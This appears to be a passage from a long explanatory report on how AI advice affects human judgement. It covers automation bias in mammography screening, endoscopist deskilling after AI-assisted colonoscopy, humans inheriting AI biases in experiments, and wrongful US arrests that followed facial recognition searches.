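Dratsch and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them ratings that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

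| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong. As in the Lahore trial, the gap includes both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

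*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a more recent study that included radiologists working without AI. The study used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm. On the cancers the AI had missed, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those with it. Some radiologists using AI therefore overlooked cancers they would probably have found without it.

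### How both results can hold

The laboratory studies measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measures the outcome over all women, for most of whom the AI is no hindrance. A rough calculation shows how much these can differ. About 80 of every 10,000 women in MASAI's AI group had cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Suppose the AI misses 16 of the 80, and radiologists working alone would find eight of those 16. If the AI's reassurance reduces their sensitivity as much as in the study that Hall describes, they find six, a loss of two cancers per 10,000 women. Screening found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women in MASAI's AI group than in the control group, and that figure already includes any such losses.

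The AI's error rate matters too. In Dratsch and colleagues' test, 30% of the AI's ratings after the first ten were wrong, and in the study that Hall describes, the AI erred on nearly half of the mammograms. Researchers need many errors to study their effect with few images, but a radiologist in a screening programme would see a cancer that the AI missed far less often. Planted errors may also differ from those an AI system makes by itself.

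The task in Sweden was easier in one respect. Radiologists in the laboratory had to choose the exact BI-RADS category, so moving from one harmless category to another could count as a mistake, whereas in screening both ratings would lead to the same decision not to recall the woman. The Swedish radiologists also looked at the images before switching on the AI's marks, and a second radiologist read the highest-risk cases. Over the months of the trial, biopsies of the women they recalled could show them which of the AI's warnings had been right.

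MASAI's designers wanted the AI to influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this influence a "beneficial bias". A low score should make a radiologist less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score should make the radiologist look harder for cancer. This benefit requires scores that are usually right, a condition the laboratory researchers deliberately removed from their experiments.

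The trial doesn't show that automation bias was absent. In an interim analysis, Lång and colleagues reasoned that access to the AI had not introduced a harmful bias, since false positives had not increased. But that shows only that radiologists were not following false alarms. Too much trust in a low score would lead to missed cancers. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 in that analysis, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in every 5,000 examinations. It must be hard to keep looking carefully when cancers are so rare, especially after the AI has rated the image as low risk. The later interval cancer result is reassuring, but it covers a period when the system was new to the radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow over time.

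### When the AI and the readers disagree

If the AI replaces one reader, its disagreements with the remaining reader go to arbitrators, so the benefit of its extra sensitivity depends on their decisions. In the estimate from the large NHS test, initial readings fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examines what arbitrators do with the AI's opinion. The study used past mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, with records covering 39 months after screening. One centre sent cases to arbitration when the two readers disagreed, and the other did so whenever either reader recommended recall. For the study, 22 qualified readers worked in pairs on the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration under these rules. When the AI was the second reader,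 they saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's recommendation and the areas it had highlighted.

After arbitration, screening with AI was no worse than screening by two human readers, within a margin of 5 percentage points, for both sensitivity and specificity. The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms. But according to Xi and Golden, they also dismissed 93 cases that the first reader had missed and the AI had correctly recommended for recall. Most of these were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening round. These dismissals may be why the study found roughly equal performance, rather than the 18% to 20% increase in cancers detected that was estimated before arbitration.

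Calling all 93 decisions careless would be unfair, because the arbitrators had to judge from faint signs whose meaning became clear only months or years later. A recall might not have led to a diagnosis at the time. The arbitrators were also right to be sceptical in general, since most AI alarms in screening are false.

In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system sent 1,345 cases for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 cases the AI flagged. They dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms. A shadow that has not changed in several years is a good reason to overrule an AI that has examined only the latest images. As with sepsis alerts, a reviewer who dismissed every flagged case would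 nearly always have been right but would have missed all 11 cancers.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* recommends developing the AI further and making it easier to explain. Better explanations might persuade arbitrators to accept more of its correct warnings, although the studies of skin cancer and other diagnoses suggest better explanations could also make false alarms more persuasive. Arbitrators might also benefit from learning what happened to the women they cleared. A biopsy may soon show whether they were right to recall a woman, but if they clear a woman who has cancer, the diagnosis can take another three years and they may never hear about it. As a result, they learn much more about the AI's false alarms than about the warnings they should have accepted.

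## What happens to human judgment after regular use of AI: colonoscopy

Regular use of AI may change how well doctors work without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (the endoscopist) uses a flexible camera to look for growths called polyps in the large bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so removing them helps prevent the disease.

### How AI marks polyps

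The AI analyses the camera's video during the examination and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review, describes the software as a "second observer" and reports that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice. But the AI can analyse only what the camera shows, so if the endoscopist doesn't look behind a fold of the bowel, both will miss any polyp there.

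The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because finding one adenoma counts as much as finding five, and the rate also depends on how many of her patients have adenomas.

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a 2026 analysis of 48 randomised trials, estimates that one system, ENDO-AID, raises the adenoma detection rate by 26%, for example from 25% to 31.5%. But many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

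### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced the AI system ENDO-AID in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while staff were getting used to the system. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

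The table shows detection rates without AI. The later figures for individual centres follow from the published counts.

| Centre | Before AI came into use | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
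| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, which carry the highest risk of cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. If endoscopists were missing more adenomas, they were mainly missing the less dangerous ones.

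### Other explanations for the fall

The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so endoscopists could not choose when to use it. If they had reserved it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate without AI would have fallen even with no loss of skill.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The later group was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should lower the detection rate. It also included more men, who have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for both, but they grouped age only as under 60 or not. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients.

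The workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

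Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If only their unaided performance had declined, and AI had raised the original rate by its usual 26%, the figure should have been about 36%. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The result is also compatible with Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that AI trials overstate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may have lost some of their unaided skill too.

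Chance may also have contributed. Centre 3 started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed. Without that centre, the fall is 4.5 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 0.6.

In published replies, doctors disagreed more about what the numbers mean than about the numbers themselves. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, describe the change as "skill reallocation". With AI detecting polyps, an endoscopist may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel surface. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori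 replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, since the AI and the change in workload arrived within weeks of each other.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

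| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists detected more polyps with AI, but the study found no lasting gain or loss in either group. After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). The unadjusted rate in the last phase, 36.3%, was higher than at the start mainly because the three endoscopists with the lowest initial rates performed very few examinations in that phase.

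This result doesn't refute the Polish one. In Poland, endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear after the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish results suggest that any loss was mainly in detecting less serious growths. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

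In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, and the best endoscopists continued to improve. But over such a long period, ordinary practice could hide a loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal Endoscopy, points out that in the same data, the rate of invasive cancers found without AI was more than twice the rate found with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. The study was observational, however, so the patients in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record.

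### Why unaided skill matters for oversight

An endoscopist has to catch what the AI misses and take over when it fails. A loss of skill makes her worse at both, but a hospital may notice it only when the AI fails. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas. The AI marks 85, and the endoscopist removes all of these and finds 6 of the other 15 herself. Without the AI, she would find 75. If her unaided detection falls by a fifth, she finds about five of the 15, so the total with AI drops only from 91 to 90. If the AI breaks down, she finds 60 instead of 75.

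Endoscopists may also lose the habit of searching. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. They infer that users wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. An endoscopist who does this will tend to miss whatever the AI misses, so errors that only the AI would have made become shared errors. This resembles the automation bias in the trials with planted errors, except that the wrong advice here is a missing box.

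### Errors that outlast the AI

People may also learn an AI system's mistakes and repeat them after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this in three experiments with a simulated diagnosis task. Participants judged from images of dark and light cells whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells did. A supposed AI system gave correct advice on every image except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong.

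The first experiment involved 169 psychology students. Those with AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images on which the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without AI. The other two experiments recruited 199 and 197 people online and also included a phase without AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the 40/60 images.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
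|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after the AI was removed. They also tended to make the same mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never advised them. This suggests that they had learned a wrong rule, although some may have needed time to start paying attention again. Doing the task alone first did not protect them. About four in five participants in the third experiment noticed that the AI made errors.

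If a hospital corrects a flaw in its AI, doctors who have absorbed the flaw may keep making the same error and reject the correct advice. But these experiments differ greatly from clinical work. Most participants had probably never made a diagnosis, the disease was fictional, and the unaided phase came immediately after the AI phase. Experienced doctors know far more about real diseases than the participants knew about this one, so they should be harder to mislead. However, the task was easy, with a clear rule that people applied almost perfectly without AI. Real images are often ambiguous, so an AI may have more influence on how doctors interpret them.

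### When people's errors return through the AI

An AI system can also learn human mistakes from its training data and amplify them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their 5,000 answers did so 65% of the time.

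Fifty new participants then judged similar groups of faces. Before seeing any AI answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. Their initial answers in each round became more biased, averaging 56% "more sad" and reaching 61% in the last block. They can't simply have copied the AI, because they gave these answers before seeing its judgment of the same faces. When another group saw answers from people instead, their judgments did not change significantly.

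The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When an AI system can't find a reliable pattern in its training data, it can still improve its score by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot showed this with two artificial sets of labels, each with a 3-point bias towards "sad". The AI kept the bias at 3 points after training on labels that were otherwise accurate, but called every group sad after training on random ones. Medical data could cause a similar problem where doctors often disagree about a diagnosis and slightly favor one answer.

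The experiment covers only one turn of the loop, from people to AI and back to people. A hospital would complete the loop if it retrained its AI on diagnoses that doctors had made with the AI's help. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from diagnosing a patient. The participants received no correction like the one a biopsy can provide when a doctor's diagnosis is wrong.

The same mechanism can improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. After they worked with one whose answers were about 25 points too high, their own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong. Asking doctors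 whether an AI system has influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias they picked up from it.

### Attempts to preserve skill

Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees, and tests of their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar practice for working doctors, either with patients or in simulations, and separate audits of their performance with and without AI. These audits could detect the hidden loss in the example of the 100 adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey, asked specialists how to reduce the risk, but their opinions can't show which methods work.

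None of these studies tested scheduled practice as a remedy. The Polish results give some reason to doubt that it would work, because the endoscopists were already working without AI in 47% of the later colonoscopies. If the AI did cause their detection rate to fall, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, for instance if a second endoscopist or the AI reviewed the video afterwards and showed the doctor which polyps she had missed. A trial could randomly assign endoscopists to unaided practice with feedback, unaided practice alone or continuous use of AI, and compare their unaided detection rates.

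In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their cell task with 175 students to test whether warnings reduce inherited errors. Some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, others read that 80% was correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. While using the AI, the three groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the images on which it was wrong. After the AI was removed, the figures were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these later differences were not statistically significant.

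In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the mistakes people inherited from the AI. In a third, people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

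## Facial recognition and wrongful arrests in the United States

In the medical studies, the AI gave an opinion about a patient the doctor was already treating. Retrospective facial recognition compares an image from an investigation with a database of known faces, so the software also influences whom the police investigate. If it leads them to the wrong person, they may gather evidence about someone whose only connection to the crime is looking like the offender.

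### From an image to a name

A search starts with a "probe image" of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. As in live facial recognition, the software compares face templates and scores their similarity. It returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring faces, and a person decides whether any of them is the offender. In Florida, 221 agencies can search FACESNXT, a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

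If the offender isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to the wrong person, but the faces will still look like him because the software searches for resemblance. A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also contains closer lookalikes. If one stranger in a million looks enough like him to fool an ordinary observer, a database of 40 million people would contain about 40 such strangers.

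The similarity score measures how alike the templates of two photographs are, on a scale that differs between products. A "93% match" is easily misread as a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former guard at a Nevada casino said in a sworn declaration that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. The guard estimated that up to half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the figure at about 10%. Even one false alert with a score of 100% would show that the score is not the probability of a correct identification.

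### Choosing from the candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people judge candidate lists. They showed participants an Australian passport applicant's photograph above eight faces that commercial software had found in a passport database. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the other half contained only lookalikes. Participants had to pick the right face or say that it wasn't there.

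| Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who review such lists at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The passport officers did no better than untrained people, and those with more years in the job were no more accurate. The specialist examiners missed the applicant's photograph about as often as the others, but they were much less likely to pick a wrong face, the mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest. The study tested only seven specialists and can't show whether their advantage came from training or talent.

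These figures do not show how often police choose the wrong face. The test used passport photographs, which are much clearer than most security camera images, but many of the paired photographs were taken years apart and participants had only 18 seconds for each list. Nobody knows how many police candidate lists include the offender. If most do not, the ability to reject every face matters even more than it did in the test.

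An analyst who passes on a name may also affect how the next person sees the photographs. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some pairs were labelled with an earlier decision about whether the two photographs showed the same person. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called a pair a match, which moved ratings by a full step on the scale. However, the labels did not make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

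For example, a detective who is unsure whether two photographs show the same person might rate them 3 out of 5. If a colleague has already called them a match, he may rate the same pair 4 and feel that he has confirmed the match. Like the clinician whose judgement shifts towards an AI's answer, he becomes more likely to accept both correct and incorrect matches.

People also struggle to correct the software's mistakes even when those mistakes should be obvious. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, participants did better with a simulated system's help than without it, but never as well as the system alone. In one test, the system was wrong only about pairs of faces that people normally judge correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants still often failed to correct it, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. The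 software's influence may be stronger when images are poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks made faces harder to compare. Shadows and low resolution could have a similar effect on police officers, although the study didn't test this.

People and software can identify faces very accurately together if they judge separately. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article by one of the researchers involved, describes a test in which combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy. But a detective who receives a single name from an analyst learns the software's answer before forming his own opinion.

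### Robert Dillon

On the evening of 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nine months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represents Dillon in a lawsuit against the city, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers. The account below comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so it consists of one side's allegations.

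An officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent images from the footage, apparently these photographs, to neighbouring forces, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through facial recognition. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU believes that the sergeant gave no warning about the image's quality and didn't say how many other candidates the search returned.

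The table shows what the police then learned about Dillon.

| Date | What happened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 | The investigator phoned Dillon, who denied involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. | A guilty man would also deny it, but police could have compared the scar with the footage. |
| 10 January 2024 | The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was "100%" sure. | Limited support, because the search had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. |
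| 12 January 2024 | A search of licence plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county from 1 to 3 November. | Independent evidence in his favour, though he could have travelled another way. |

The ACLU believes the investigation then stopped for six months. On 31 July 2024 the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application included the "93% match" and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call and the result from the licence plate cameras. Police arrested Dillon on 26 August and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

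The manager said she had seen the man in the restaurant several times and called him a regular customer, which may have made her seem a strong witness. But if her memory was reliable, the man probably wasn't Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular. The application didn't mention where Dillon lived or that the manager had called the man a regular.

The investigator had other ways to check. The man had apparently ordered online, so the restaurant might have had a name or payment details, and older footage might have shown him more clearly. The ACLU believes that police did not ask for the order details or the older footage. This evidence could have identified the offender without a facial recognition search.

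Several people could have stopped the arrest, including the sergeant, the investigator, a prosecutor and the judge. Each relied at least partly on what the previous person had passed on. Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office had supplied the "93% match", said he would probably throw out an officer who came to him with a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACESNXT, said that results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely solely on one. The ACLU of Florida's original complaint, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended complaint does not.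 According to News From The States, the city said it does not comment on pending litigation.

### Why a line-up can repeat the error

In a photo line-up, police mix the suspect's picture with "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent. The fillers should resemble the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. If the suspect is innocent and police found him by ordinary means, he may look no more like the offender than the fillers do, and a witness who guesses will usually choose someone else.

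A face search breaks this protection because the software picks the suspect, from perhaps millions of people, for his resemblance to the offender. Police then choose fillers who look like the suspect, and these will probably resemble the offender less than he does. A witness with an honest but imperfect memory may then pick an innocent suspect because he is the closest match. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, makes the same point in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*.

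The value of the witness's choice depends on how much more often witnesses pick guilty suspects than innocent ones:

strength of the identification = chance of picking the suspect if he is guilty / chance of picking him if he is innocent

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. She picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time in an ordinary line-up, but 40% of the time if a face search found him. These figures are invented to show how large the difference could be. An ordinary identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 6, while one that follows a face search multiplies them by only 1.5. If the probability of guilt was 25% beforehand, it rises to 67% after an ordinary identification, but only to 33% after one that follows a face search. A detective who ignored this difference would wrongly conclude that the suspect found by the face search was probably guilty.

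This is correlation neglect, as with the doctor who counts the shadow on an X-ray twice. The ACLU goes further, arguing that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the software's error. That would be strictly true only if witnesses picked the lookalike as often as the real offender. A witness may remember a scar or a way of moving that the probe image doesn't show, so a line-up can still add some information, especially if the witness rejects the suspect.

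White and colleagues' results support the concern about lookalikes. Their participants made more mistakes than people in earlier tests, even on lists that didn't contain the applicant. The researchers suggest that software searching a huge database finds faces that are harder to tell apart than those chosen by hand. Police could make line-ups fairer by taking fillers from the same candidate list, but they would have to be sure that none of those people was the offender.

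### Jalil Richardson

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was also responsible for the arrest of Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store car park and later learned that it was stolen. Investigators ran an image from the car park's security footage through facial recognition. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the search returned Richardson's name as an "85 percent match".

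Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. The only other investigative step Reason identified was a line-up that police showed to the witness and his brother. The two men could not independently confirm the search result, because the line-up was built around it and Richardson's resemblance to the seller could mislead them both.

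Police arrested Richardson in March 2026. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. He also says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. A call to his employer before the arrest might have cleared him.

The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it is wrong to assume the technology was the deciding factor. Officers may have sincerely believed this if they counted the line-up as a separate tool. The office's statement includes no evidence, independent of Richardson's appearance, that connected him to the sale.

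New information can correct a mistake only if the officer is still willing to reconsider. An officer spoke to Dillon before the arrest, but the conversation made no difference, and Dillon remembers the investigator telling him, "I'm convinced it's you." In Western Australia, officers expected some alerts to be wrong, and they reportedly discovered nine wrong alerts by talking to the people concerned.

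### Other ways an error gains support

Police don't always use a line-up. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, write that a bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with Williams's name, which led to warrants from three counties.

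The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county's investigation. Those detectives could have taken this as an identification by a person and the suspicion of another police force, although both came from the same search. Officers then compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. Howard and colleagues' experiment suggests that they may have accepted a weaker resemblance because they already had a name.

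Angela Lipps of Tennessee also spent about six months in custody after a facial recognition search wrongly linked her to bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. The search may not account for the whole period, because Tennessee held her for the first 108 days over alleged probation violations in older cases, according to SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale*. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo, in its reply to her lawsuit, acknowledges that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training. The city denies breaking the law and says investigators also used other methods.

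Even strong independent evidence may not change an officer's mind. In Reno, a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned. Killinger had a driving licence in his own name that met federal identity standards, but the arresting officer suggested that an employee of the licensing agency might have been involved in a conspiracy. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

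A wrongful arrest can also follow a search that correctly identifies the person in a photograph. In a case that came to light in 2026, a sex offender on a dating app contacted an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl and sent two photographs copied from a stranger's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through FACESNXT, found the man in the pictures and arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

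Police needed evidence of who controlled the account, but they mistakenly assumed that the person in the photographs had sent them. More accurate software would not have prevented this arrest, and an expert comparing the faces would have confirmed the match. Fake identity cards create the same risk, because a fraudster can use someone else's photograph. The investigations of Richardson and Lipps both involved fake cards, but it is unclear whose photographs were on them.

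### What police records show

In January 2025 the Washington Post published a review of how police use facial recognition. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used it, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

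That is 65% of the departments with usable records. Among all 40 that shared records, the figure could be anywhere from 38% to 80%, depending on what the 17 without usable records did. The 35 departments that did not share records could be better or worse. Because the review counts a department that did this once the same as one that did it every week, it shows that the practice extends beyond a few forces, but not how common it is.

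The reporters also examined eight wrongful arrests. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of them, collect key evidence in five and consider the suspect's physical characteristics in three. For example, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. In the records the Post reviewed, some officers called uncorroborated results a "100% match".

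### Counting wrongful arrests and useful searches

The ACLU keeps the most detailed public list of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. It had 14 names in spring 2026, and Richardson's became the 15th. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine cases as of March 2026, so the number of known cases varies by source. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

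The list leaves out the supermarket manager, whose arrest followed a correct match, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Counting both men, there are at least 17 known cases.

The known wrongful arrests are mainly those in which the suspect found out about the facial recognition search and could show that it was wrong. Defendants often never learn that a search led to their arrest, because prosecutors don't have to tell them. Someone without time cards or bank records may be unable to prove that he was elsewhere, and an innocent person may plead guilty. Dividing the number of known cases by the number of searches would therefore not give an error rate, even if someone knew how many searches police had made.

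For the same reason, the share of cases that involved a line-up doesn't measure how often line-ups go wrong. The list leaves out every line-up in which a witness correctly identified or rejected the suspect.

Facial recognition searches have also helped police. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they led to 2,878 arrests by the New York Police Department in the first five years of use. Child protection organisations have used the technology to identify victims of sex trafficking. In these cases, a search may be the only way to identify a child in a photograph, and a wrong candidate may do less harm if investigators check the name before they approach anyone.

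The New York figure is harder to interpret. It includes every arrest that followed a search, whether or not police had the right person, and some of the suspects might have been identified without the search. To compare benefits and harms, a department would have to record every search, every name it passed on, the other evidence and the outcome of each case. The Post found that few departments keep such records.

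### Detroit's rules on line-ups

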